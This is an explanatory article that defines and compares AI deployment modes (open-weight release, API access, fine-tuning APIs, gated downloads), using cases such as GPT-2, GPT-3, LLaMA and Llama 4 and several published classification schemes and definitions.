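# Definitions of AI deployment modes: open-weight release, API access and fine-tuning services

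## What is delivered when an AI model is released

Some AI developers publish a model as a file that anyone may download. Others keep the file on their own computers and let people use the model over the internet, through a website or through software that sends requests. Some also let customers order a version adapted to their own data, which stays on the developer's computers too. A *delivery arrangement* is the specific way particular users get a particular model at a particular time. *Deployment modes* are the categories into which people sort these arrangements, such as "open-weight release" and "API access". Legislators, company safety teams and researchers all attach consequences to these categories, but they do not all define them the same way.

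Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what a model physically is and what using it involves. Suppose a company called Alder has built a language model called Heron, which takes in text and produces text in reply.

### The file and what people do with it

Heron consists mostly of numbers called weights. NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes weights as the numerical values that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Alder's engineers chose an architecture, which is the pattern of calculations that uses the weights. They then ran a training program that repeatedly compared Heron's predictions with a large amount of real text and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. If Heron has 8 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, the resulting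 file is 16 gigabytes. Producing such a file can cost millions of dollars but copying it costs almost nothing, and much of the argument about release stems from this difference.

A model file does nothing until someone loads its weights into a program and runs it, a process called *inference*. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) call a model on its own an "inert artifact" in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, an article on generative AI for copyright lawyers. The program converts the user's text (the prompt) into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Every reply uses computing power, and a large model needs hardware that few people own, so Solaiman (2023) warns in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that being allowed to download a model does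 not mean being able to run it.

*Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from a model's finished weights. Suppose a hospital wants Heron to summarise patient notes in the hospital's own style. It collects a few thousand notes with good summaries, and a training program adjusts Heron's weights until the output resembles the examples. This produces a second set of weights and leaves the first intact. Lee and colleagues describe ordinary training as turning data into a model, and fine-tuning as turning one model into another. Anyone who has the new weights can fine-tune them again, so "base model" and "fine-tuned model" are relative terms. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that earlier training added, such as Heron's refusals if Alder trained it to refuse certain requests.

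*Hosting* means running a model on machines one controls and letting other people use it remotely. The host may offer a chat page or an *API* (application programming interface), which is a fixed format in which other people's programs send requests and receive outputs. A *licence* is a legal permission with conditions. For example, Alder might allow research but forbid commercial use, or forbid using Heron's output to train a competitor. A licence binds people but has no effect on the file. Lee and colleagues call it impossible to enforce a ban on particular uses once the weights are out. NTIA says only that such terms can be hard to enforce, which seems closer to the truth, since a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will usually comply.

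### Three routes for one model

Suppose Alder puts Heron's weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files, and a programmer downloads a complete copy. She can run inference on her own computer or on one rented from a cloud company, and in either case she controls the copy. Alder may see the number of downloads, but it does not see her prompts, the outputs, or whether she has fine-tuned the model. If Alder removes the file from the website, she keeps her copy, and any copies she has passed on also remain. NTIA treats the developer's loss of control and loss of visibility as parts of the same event. It adds that this arrangement appeals to hospitals and banks because they can use the model without sharing any data with its developer.

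A travel agency builds a chatbot on Heron, a model that Alder offers through an API. When a traveller types a question, the agency's program sends it to Alder's servers, which run the inference and return a reply. The traveller may not know that Alder exists. The agency never holds the weights. It can see its own traffic, and so can Alder, subject to the contract's terms on keeping records. Alder can also slow the agency's requests, refuse some of them, close the account, or put a newer model behind the same address without asking.

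Seeing a hosted model's traffic can help its provider detect and stop misuse. In a submission to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using two of its hosted models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that with the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. OpenAI sells API access and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but it describes the mechanism correctly.

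The hospital asks Alder to do the fine-tuning and uploads its notes and summaries. Alder's machines run the training and store the new weights, and the hospital receives a name under which it can call its own version through the API. Alder holds both the original and the adapted weights, runs every later query, and can see both the training examples and how the model is used. The hospital cannot open, copy or move the model it has adapted. If it had downloaded Heron, it could have done the same fine-tuning on its own machines without Alder knowing. Keeping the weights does not guarantee Alder that the adapted version will behave like the original. NTIA notes that users have bypassed the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them through an API.

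### The model and the system around it

The travel agency's customers use Heron through other software, which handles both their questions and the replies. Lee and colleagues describe the usual additions to a model. A hosted service often adds its own instructions to the user's prompt to change how the model responds. It may also use filters to block certain prompts from reaching the model or certain outputs from reaching the user. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, blocks offensive words in prompts. These filters can work without changing the model's weights. A developer may also connect the model to tools, such as a search engine, and every service needs an interface.

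The whole assembly is usually called an AI *system*, and the *model* is one part of it. The boundary between the two is not fully settled. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which just described the model as part of a system. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the weights) and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Similarly, under Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

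A developer can deliver the model, the system or both. The programmer who downloaded Heron received the model and has to add any filters she wants. Even if Alder includes its filters with the weights, she can leave them out, and OpenAI concedes that this problem affects any safeguard outside the weights. The travel agency uses a system and can reach the model only through it. Some developers offer both. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion and also ran DreamStudio, a website built on the same model. Lee and colleagues caution that when a company delivers a model in two ways, the versions may differ and users may not learn of it. A safety test of the website is therefore weak evidence about the downloadable weights.

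Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether they were dealing with a model or the application built on it. Sun and colleagues recount a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added caused the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority faced the reverse problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT then used. It lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, although any personal data that training had left in the weights was presumably still there.

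### From GPT-2 to LLaMA

OpenAI published the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1. The argument over release began with its successor, GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2 and said that OpenAI would withhold the full 1.5-billion-parameter model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI also withheld the training data and training code, but published a much smaller version of the model for researchers. In May it named this policy *staged release*, which meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to look for harm. It then published a 345-million-parameter version and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. It published the 774-million-parameter version in August.

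OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model nine months after it first announced GPT-2. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, the model's text had scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the increase seemed small. Another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know of every threat, and a developer cannot monitor how people use weights they have downloaded.

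In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API instead of distributing the model's files as it had before (OpenAI, 2020). Access was at first limited to approved customers, who had to pass a review before their products could go live. OpenAI gave three reasons for using an API. Selling access would pay for research. The models were so large that hardly anyone but big companies could have run them. OpenAI could also adjust or end API access if an application turned out to be harmful, which it could not do with a published model. The resulting description of GPT-3 as an "API-only" model needs two corrections. Three months later, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). The launch announcement also mentioned training on examples that customers provided, although Solaiman gives the original GPT-3 API as an example of one that only allowed queries.

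Other large companies were also closing their models, and many published at most a paper. Meta presented LLaMA as an answer to this. Its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), opened by saying that Meta was "publicly releasing" the model in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. But it also said that the licence ruled out commercial use and that Meta would grant access case by case to researchers who applied. Guillaume Lample, one of LLaMA's creators, wrote the same day that the weights were "open and available". Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023), a blog post that quoted him, said more accurately in its headline that researchers could apply.

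The restriction lasted a week. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by BitTorrent, a file-sharing method that needs no central server. Meta told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it stood by its release strategy (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*). A similar leak had occurred the year before, when the weights of Stable Diffusion got out 12 days after Stability AI began offering the model in hosted form only. Solaiman concludes that gating a download is unreliable as a technical barrier, though it still hinders sharing somewhat. In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for open download, but the licence forbade using it to improve rival language models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that it was "not a fully open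 source system".

### One label, several meanings

LLaMA, as it stood in the spring of 2023, has been given several labels. Meta said it was "publicly releasing" the model, and Lample called it "open". Lee and colleagues cite it as an example of a "semi-closed" model, because Meta released the parameters without the information about training data that they expect of a truly open-source one. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They described the approval process and the leak correctly but still listed LLaMA among "open source AI models". They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API instead. They were worried that nobody could now recall the copies, which would be true whatever the licence allowed and whether or not Meta had published its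 training data. For someone who wants to build a product on the model, though, the licence is the first thing to check.

Imprecise release terms can mislead people about legal duties and safety. The EU's AI Act exempts some general-purpose models from certain transparency duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, the exemption is for models with public weights and a free and open-source licence, so a developer who calls a model "open" when only its weights are public may be wrong about its legal position. "Available to approved researchers" suggests that the developer knows who has the model, but in LLaMA's case that stopped being true within days.

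Research findings also depend on how releases are classified. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, divides 47 model releases into 23 open and 24 closed and examines US government bonds in the weeks around each. Long-term yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. When the two groups were pooled, the effect almost disappeared. He warns that the data are few and that the rise around open releases is sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. He also specifies that "open" means open weights, since most of the developers published neither their training data nor the code that produced the model. Under the stricter definition that Lee and colleagues prefer, many of his open models would count as closed.

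## Criteria for telling deployment modes apart

Several researchers have tried to replace the words "open" and "closed" with something more exact. Some rank deployment modes, from those where no outsider can use the model to those where the developer releases everything. Others describe each mode along several dimensions without ranking the results. Researchers sometimes classify the same model differently, usually because they are looking at different features of how it is deployed.

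### Three ladders

Solaiman studied generative AI systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 and sorted them into six levels of access. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, drew on Solaiman's work to define seven levels for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Brammer wanted to judge how each level affects risk, and consulted a working group of AI developers and researchers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, gives another set of seven levels. The table below aligns the three sets by what people outside the company receive.

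| What outsiders get | Solaiman | Brammer | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the model | Fully closed | Fully closed; paper publication | Fully closed |
| Access that widens in steps | Gradual or staged release | No separate level | No separate level |
| Use through a website or app | Hosted access | Query API access | Hosted access |
| Requests from their own programs | Cloud-based or API access | Query API access; modular API access | API access to model |
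| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | No separate level | No level | API access to fine-tuning |
| Weights to download | Downloadable | Gated downloadable; non-gated downloadable | Open-weight |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Fully open | Fully open | Weights, data and code with use restrictions |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | Fully open | Fully open | Fully open |

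Solaiman's staged release level describes the timing of a release, so it fits awkwardly beside the other levels. Solaiman places GPT-2 at this level, although anyone could download the whole model by the end of 2019. It is easier to describe a staged release as a series of delivery arrangements.

Brammer's paper-publication level covers a developer who describes a model without letting anyone use it, though a detailed paper can still help others build something similar. Her modular API level serves research by letting users learn something about how the developer trained the model, while controls stop them from modifying or fine-tuning it. None of her levels fits the hospital that had Alder fine-tune Heron, because users at the query level get only outputs and the modular level rules out fine-tuning. Solaiman mentions fine-tuning as a function that a developer can add to an API, but only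 Bengio and colleagues give it a separate level.

The three also treat gates differently. A developer gates a model when it selects who may use it, for instance by making people apply. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download, though a fully open system cannot have a gate. Brammer puts gated and ungated access on separate rungs, but only for downloads, so her ladder does not distinguish an API with a waiting list from one without. Bengio and colleagues do not account for gates.

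Licences cause the clearest disagreement. BLOOM is a multilingual language model that more than 1,000 volunteer researchers developed in public. Solaiman and Brammer both call it fully open because its developers released all its components. Bengio and colleagues put it one level below the top because its licence restricts how people may use it. But they ignore licences at lower levels. They put Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 at the same open-weight level, although the R1 licence allows commercial use and any modification while Meta restricts both who may use Llama and for what.

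A ladder can also hide a plain error in classifying a model. Brammer lists Mistral 7B, a language model from the French company Mistral, as fully open, which she defines as having all components public. But Mistral has withheld the training data and even information about it, as *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) points out, so by Brammer's own definitions the model belongs one level lower. Mistral's Arthur Mensch said that competition prevented the company from sharing the details.

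### Schemes with several dimensions

*Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025), a policy paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes openness along three axes: materials (what a developer publishes), permissions (what other people may do) and production context (how people organise a model's development and maintenance). It also names three baselines: publicly available weights, open weights and open-source AI. The first two presumably differ in permissions. On that reading, Llama 4 has publicly available weights and R1 has open weights.

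Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, distinguish three things that a ladder combines. *Model aspects* are the parts of a model and the information about it, such as weights, code, training data and outputs. *Access styles* are what someone can do with an aspect, such as sampling outputs, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying. *Access groups* are the people who get that access, ranging from the developer's staff to government institutes, outside auditors and the general public. For example, a developer might let the general public sample a model's outputs through a free chat page while letting three auditors inspect its weights, so a ladder would need to place the model on two rungs.

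Kembery and colleagues call existing lists of access styles provisional, since future models may allow new ones. They also warn that people can sometimes use access to one part of a model to learn about another. Solaiman gives the example of people who used testing software from the research group EleutherAI to work out, through OpenAI's API, how many parameters the GPT-3 models had.

Nobel and colleagues divide AI into the most parts. They name eight components and argue that each has its own spectrum of openness. Four are data, source code, weights and system prompts, the standing instructions that a host adds to whatever the user types. Operational controls and records include filters, documentation and usage logs, and the application layer is the software through which people use the model. The last two are compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and the "human layer", meaning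 who gets to work on AI and whether they can change jobs or share what they know.

Their scheme makes it easy to find cases that a single scale from closed to open cannot describe. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models but does not release their weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data or training code. Claude is more open about the instructions it follows, but R1 is more open to someone who wants to run a model on a hospital's own computers.

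### Six criteria

Together, these schemes support six criteria for describing a delivery arrangement: components handed over, custody of the weights, permitted operations, eligibility, licence terms and continuing control. This list is a synthesis, since none of the published schemes contains exactly these six, and some of their creators might object to having their categories split.

*Components handed over* are the parts of the model that users receive. Solaiman sorts them into three overlapping groups: the model itself, material for analysing its risks (such as documentation and test results) and material for reproducing it (such as training code and settings). The groups overlap because training data is needed to reproduce a model exactly and can also be examined for bias. This criterion covers the Foundation for American Innovation's materials, Kembery and colleagues' aspects and most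 of Nobel and colleagues' components.

*Custody of the weights* concerns who holds a usable copy and decides where it runs. None of the schemes lists it as a separate dimension, but all three ladders have a break at the point where the model leaves the developer's servers, and Brammer defines both of her API levels partly by the model staying on those servers. Custody needs its own entry because it does not always follow from what the user receives. If a cloud company downloads Heron and sells access to it, the cloud company's customers receive only outputs, as Alder's customers do, but Alder does not decide where that copy runs.

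*Permitted operations* are what a user can technically do under the arrangement, regardless of the contract terms. Kembery and colleagues' access styles are the best vocabulary for describing these operations. Bengio and colleagues also use this criterion to distinguish an API that only answers requests from one that also offers fine-tuning, since the developer keeps the weights in both cases.

*Eligibility* concerns who may use the model. It covers Solaiman's choice between gated and public release, Brammer's two levels of download, and Kembery and colleagues' access groups. A gate can be strict or nearly meaningless, as Brammer counts both a real application process and simple account registration as gates.

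*Licence terms* set out what an eligible user may legally do. They correspond to the Foundation for American Innovation's permissions and to the difference between Bengio and colleagues' top two rungs. Nobel and colleagues show how much these terms can vary even among models with public weights. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence for Llama, and it publishes a list of forbidden uses. Licence terms are separate from permitted operations because a licence does not change what a user can technically do with a file or service. For example, an API customer may be free to sell anything she makes with Heron but have no way to look inside it.

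*Continuing control* is the developer's ability to monitor, change or withdraw the model after delivery. Brammer and Solaiman both associate it with API access. Bengio and colleagues write that a host can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install the corrected version.

The six criteria omit some parts of the published schemes. Production context and the human layer concern how people build a model. Alder could use the same staff and procedures whether it published Heron's weights or kept them, so these features cannot distinguish deployment modes. Compute strongly affects whether people can use what they download, but this depends on the users' circumstances as much as on how the model is delivered.

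Leaving such things out is a problem if the aim is to define openness in general. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), Tamara Paris, AJung Moon and Jin Guo sorted 98 concepts of openness from different disciplines into a taxonomy and used it to look for gaps in how people discuss open AI. They concluded that the discussion relies heavily on open-source software, and called for a broader view that also includes the actions by which people make something open and the ethical aims that openness serves. Nobel and colleagues describe the paper's focus as interactivity, freedom and inclusiveness. Permitted operations and licence terms cover some of what "interactivity" and "freedom" suggest, but none of the six criteria covers inclusiveness, in the sense of who takes part in making a model. The criteria are enough to describe how Alder delivers Heron, but not to determine whether Alder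 is an open organisation.

### Why one ranking is not enough

Suppose a developer, Alder, offers its model Heron in two ways. Academics can apply to download the weights, but Alder rejects some applicants, and the licence forbids commercial use. Alder also runs a fine-tuning API for anyone with a payment card, and lets customers sell whatever they build with it.

Approved academics get their own copy of the weights and customers of the fine-tuning API do not, so the download is more open on four criteria: components handed over, custody, permitted operations and continuing control (the developer keeps less of it). The fine-tuning API is more open on eligibility and licence terms. A start-up that wants to sell a tool for drafting contracts can use the API but not the download. A scientist who wants to study what happens inside the model as it produces an answer needs the download.

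One arrangement clearly outranks another if it is at least as open on all six criteria and more open on at least one. For example, an open-weight release under a permissive licence outranks Alder's gated download. This ordering is *partial*, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. A ladder would have to rank every pair, including those this ordering leaves unranked, such as the gated download and the fine-tuning API.

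Adding up points does not solve the problem, because the total depends on how much weight the scorer gives each criterion. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* describes approaches that score a system on several attributes and report a total such as "7 out of 9". Suppose a scorer gives one point per criterion to whichever of Alder's two arrangements is more open. The download wins by 4 to 2. If eligibility and licence terms count double, they tie 4–4, and if those criteria count triple, the API wins by 6 to 4. Alder's arrangements are the same in all three cases, but a reader who sees only the total cannot tell how the scorer weighted the criteria.

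A model's rung on an access ladder is also an unreliable measure of its danger, because each step up can have a different effect. Kembery and colleagues warn that talk of a "spectrum" can suggest that the uses of a model grow in a straight line with access, or in the same way in every field. Brammer and her working group rated six kinds of risk at each of her seven levels of access, and judged that four of them, including malicious use, increase with access. The risk of reinforcing social biases goes up and down. The risk of a "race to the bottom", in which companies cut corners to release models sooner, is low when a model is fully closed, medium when the developer publishes a paper about it, and low again when the developer offers a query API. Competitors may learn more from a paper than from an API, although an API is far more useful to everyone else. These ratings are expert opinion,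 not measurements, and Brammer herself calls the ladder "necessarily reductive".

### Five common arrangements

The next table describes five arrangements using the six criteria. It shows the usual case, with the developer as host, but some companies' arrangements differ.

| Criterion | Chat application | API | Fine-tuning API | Gated download | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components handed over | None; users get outputs | None; users get outputs | None; users get outputs from an adapted version | Weights, usually with code to run them | Weights, usually with code to run them |
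| Custody of the weights | Developer | Developer | Developer, including the adapted weights | Developer and every approved user | Anyone who downloads a copy |
| Permitted operations | Typing prompts and using the app's features | Sending prompts from a program | Sending prompts and training on one's own data | Running, inspecting, modifying, fine-tuning and copying | Running, inspecting, modifying, fine-tuning and copying |
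| Eligibility | Usually anyone who signs up | Usually any paying customer | Paying customers, sometimes after approval | Applicants who are approved or accept terms | Anyone |
| Licence terms | Terms of service | Terms of service, often with rules for products | Terms of service, with rules on training data | Often research only, but varies | From almost no conditions to lists of forbidden uses |
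| Continuing control | Can monitor, change or withdraw | Can monitor, change or withdraw | Can monitor, change or withdraw, including the adapted version | Can refuse new applicants; little hold on existing copies | Can remove its own download page; no hold on existing copies |

A gated download differs from an open-weight release mainly in who is eligible to get the weights. Once approved users have the file, they can do anything with it that the public could do with published weights, including share it. Brammer similarly calls the risks of gated and non-gated downloads "marginally different". The gate matters until an approved user shares the weights, which took about a week in the case of LLaMA.

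The chat application, the API and the fine-tuning API have the same entries for custody and almost the same for continuing control, and the host can switch off all three. They differ mainly in what users can do. A travel agency with API access can build a product, which a chat user cannot, and a hospital with fine-tuning access can change how the model behaves.

Eligibility and licence terms are the hardest criteria to determine, because readers can infer little about them from the name of a deployment mode. An API may be open to the public or only to a dozen selected companies, and an open-weight release may come with hardly any conditions or with pages of them. Anyone who reports that a model is "available through an API" has established custody and most of continuing control, but still needs to specify who can use the API and on what terms.

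### A spectrum or a single line

People disagree about how much these differences should matter. Some treat openness as a spectrum, or as several. Others think publishing the weights is so important that it should determine whether a model is called "open" or "closed".

People who design classifications commonly treat openness as a spectrum. *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, describes different degrees of openness and explains why "open source", a term from software, does not fully capture AI. A bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives, quoted by Nobel and colleagues, found "a continuum of different forms of AI model availability and transparency". Nobel and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no test worked better for software because a programmer with the source code and a licence to change it had almost everything she needed. In AI, source code is one of several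 components and often not the most important one.

Their best argument is that if lawmakers treat openness as all or nothing, anyone worried about its risks will want to prohibit it. They observe that governments never came close to outlawing open-source software as a whole, but that some AI proposals would in practice have prevented companies from publishing the weights of certain advanced models. One example is a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required safeguards after release that no developer can apply to weights it has already published. A legislator who considers each component separately has more choices, such as requiring documentation or paying for public datasets without restricting the weights.

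This is a reasonable worry, but drawing a line does not commit anyone to banning what lies beyond it. NTIA's 2024 report focused almost entirely on weights, a focus that Nobel and colleagues criticise, but the White House said at the time that it saw no need to restrict open-weight models. A line can also mark where a developer should run extra tests or get an exemption.

The case for a single dividing line, based on whether the weights are published, is that a developer can't undo publication but can reverse almost every other decision about delivery. Bengio and colleagues grant that removing the file from a hosting website will stop many casual users, but not a determined person. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the main potential benefits of open models to anyone being able to access, inspect and alter their weights. If both the harms and the benefits come from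 publishing the weights, it makes sense to ask first whether they have been published.

Nobel and colleagues' own data give this side some further support. Their appendix records what the developers of ten well-known models, all released by the end of 2025, have made public. Six of the ten have public weights, and all six also come with public code for running them and run on hardware that anyone can buy. The four models with private weights have neither. The developers publish no continuing usage logs or performance records for any of the ten, and only one model, Nvidia's Nemotron-4, comes with even part of its training data. So although the components could in theory vary independently, in this sample the weights predict most of the rest, which makes them a good criterion if only one can be used. However, the sample is small, and it leaves out system prompts, which Anthropic publishes without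 the weights. Licences also differ among the six models with public weights, with four under permissive terms and two, Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 3, under restrictive ones.

A defender of the spectrum can reply that the line should move slightly, from publication to custody. Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights without having published them. Bengio and colleagues write that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published ones, potentially without any of the precautions that a developer takes before a planned release. A delivery is hard to reverse because someone else has custody of a usable copy. Publication is the most common and most complete way for that to happen, but a line at custody would also include gated downloads and leaks.

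A more serious problem is that the line between open and closed doesn't distinguish among models whose weights stay private. A chat page and a fine-tuning API are both "closed", yet a customer of the fine-tuning API may be able to train away the model's refusals. Kembery and colleagues complain that researchers have concentrated on weights and neglected new combinations of access. They suggest that developers consider fine-tuning APIs because they support more uses and remain reversible. That suggestion can't be stated in terms of open and closed models, since it involves permitting users more operations while the developer keeps custody of the weights and continuing control.

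Release can be treated both as a spectrum and as a division between models with public weights and models without them. Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum with seven levels, then devote their chapter to the three at which the public can download the weights. They use the division to decide which models raise the problem of recall, and the levels to describe what else a developer has released. The division alone is not enough for the second purpose, because a model with public weights may have private training data, and users may be able to fine-tune a model whose weights are private.

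## Open-weight release

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights for the public to download. Most people who use the term would accept this, but they disagree about which other files must come with the weights, whether the developer can require people to apply for access, and whether weights still count as "open" if the licence forbids some uses. In *Toward an Open Weights Definition*, Meeker (2023) proposed an early definition and wrote that its exact content mattered less than having one everyone could trust. There are now several competing definitions, which classify some of the best-known models differently.

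### Definitions in use

The broadest definition comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as open-weight if the public can download its parameters, even if nothing else is released. The framework is for developers whose models are close to the most capable in existence, and is meant to help them manage risks once they can no longer control how people use a model. For that purpose, it makes little difference whether the training data is also public.

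In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), describes open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". "Can" might refer to ability or to legal permission. Llama 4 would not qualify under the legal reading, because Meta's licence requires the very largest companies to ask for separate permission to use it. Since Meta signed the letter, it presumably did not intend that reading.

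In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine when an experiment on a language model can support a general conclusion. They call a model open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain the probability of every possible next token. They set no conditions on the licence or on who else can get the files.

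The Open Weight Definition is stricter about permission, requiring that anyone be able to download, use and share the model free of charge, for any purpose and without asking. Open Source Alliance's press release *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* (2025) announced a draft in January 2025 as a label for developers who withhold their training data and might otherwise call their models open source. The group planned to present a final version in Paris that February and did unveil the definition there (*Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”*, 2025), but a year later the project's page, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, still listed it as "Draft v0.1".

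In May 2026, the G7's digital ministers approved non-binding labels for two kinds of open-weight release (G7, 2026). "Open Weights AI" is free of charge under an open-source licence and includes the weights and the code needed to deploy it. "Weights Available AI" includes the same files, also for free, but its licence restricts how people may use them, for instance by purpose or country.

The table applies each definition to four real cases and to an imaginary one, in which Alder publishes Heron's weights and nothing else.

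| Case | Tse and colleagues | Nvidia letter | Michaelov and colleagues | Open Source Alliance | G7 "Open Weights AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1: public download, permissive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 4: public download, restrictive licence | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | No; "Weights Available AI" |
| LLaMA in February 2023: approved researchers only | No | No | Yes, for an approved researcher | No | No; perhaps "Weights Available AI" |
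| LLaMA after the leak | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | Yes, if the files are complete | No | No |
| Heron's weights with no other files | Yes, read literally | No | No | Unclear | No |

### Which files have to be there

A language model's *tokenizer* cuts text into fragments and gives each one a number. If Heron's tokenizer turns "patient" into 4,711, Heron learned during training what tends to follow 4,711. Someone who runs Heron with another model's tokenizer might send 4,711 for "harbour", and the reply would be nonsense. The architecture is just as necessary, because it specifies how to arrange the long list of 8 billion weights into tables and in what order to use the tables. An engineer can sometimes work this out from the labels inside the file.

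Michaelov and colleagues also require code that gives the full set of probabilities, because much research depends on them. Suppose researchers at a hospital want to know what probability Heron assigns to a diagnosis. They can read it from their own copy of the model. If they ask a chat product how confident it is, it generates an answer that may not match the probabilities the model calculated. The G7 labels are less strict, and let Alder either supply code to run Heron or make sure that the standard programs can run it.

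The definition of an open-weight release should include the files needed to run the model, such as its tokenizer. Custody means holding a usable copy, and nobody can use Heron without its tokenizer. The definition need not include training code or training data, since a person can run and fine-tune a model without either. When Tse and colleagues write that the weights alone are enough, they are contrasting such releases with ones that include the training data and training code. The dangers they describe, such as people fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, all require a model that runs.

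### Who can get them

Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied, so most of these definitions would class it as a gated download rather than an open-weight release. Michaelov and colleagues could accept it because approved scientists had everything they needed to run a fixed copy, but a regulator would care more about the people Meta turned away.

Some access requirements are also so minimal that they hardly matter. Meta has asked people who download later Llama models to register and accept its licence. These are formally gated downloads, but nearly everyone classes the models as open-weight. The useful test is whether the developer selects who gets the file. If anyone who fills in the form receives it, the weights are public for most purposes, although the Open Source Alliance might still object because, under its draft, people must not have to ask for access.

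Price can exclude people too. If Alder sold Heron's weights to anyone for $10,000, the public could in a sense download them, but the model would fit neither of the G7's labels, both of which require a model to be free. Tse and colleagues do not mention price in their definition. Selling the weights would weaken Alder's control almost as much as giving them away, since any buyer could copy them.

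After the leak, LLaMA's parameters were "publicly available for download", in Tse and colleagues' words, even though Meta had not published them. Someone estimating how criminals might use LLaMA should treat it like a published model, since anyone could obtain and run it. Someone judging whether Meta met its duties before a release should not treat it that way, because Meta did not decide to make the weights public or give the downloaders a licence. The clearest description is that the leaked LLaMA had public weights but no open-weight release. The same description would fit if an approved academic posted Alder's gated weights on a public website.

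### Whether the licence counts

Definitions of "open-weight" differ most sharply over whether the licence must be open-source. All six models with public weights in Nobel and colleagues' sample are open-weight if the licence doesn't matter, but requiring an open-source licence excludes Llama 4 and Gemma 3. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, takes the stricter view, describing open weights as parameters that a developer shares under an OSI-approved licence.

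A good argument for the strict approach is that someone building a product needs to know whether the model's developer can object to it, and may take "open" as a promise that the developer can't. The G7's second label helps prevent that misunderstanding without treating Llama 4 as being as closed as a model on Alder's servers.

Publishing Llama 4 under a restrictive licence was as hard to undo as publishing R1 under a permissive one. If "open-weight" excludes Llama 4, people discussing misuse need another word for the larger group that includes both. "Open-weight release" is therefore better used for the act of publication, with the licence stated separately. Researchers and developers commonly use the term this way, although the G7 ministers used "Open Weights" more narrowly.

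Even a permissive licence leaves practical limits on what users can do. The Open Source Alliance acknowledges that people with only the weights can study a model's outputs and fine-tune it, but cannot fully remove data already used in training or retrain the model from scratch.

### Whether the developer runs the same version

None of these definitions requires the published model to match the one the developer offers its customers. Alder could publish an 8-billion-parameter Heron while its chat page runs a much larger one. Even if the weights are identical, the system around the model can make the chat page behave differently. Michaelov and colleagues warn that outsiders can't tell which part of such a product is responsible for a good or bad answer. They cite an experiment in which connecting a model to a calculator improved its arithmetic.

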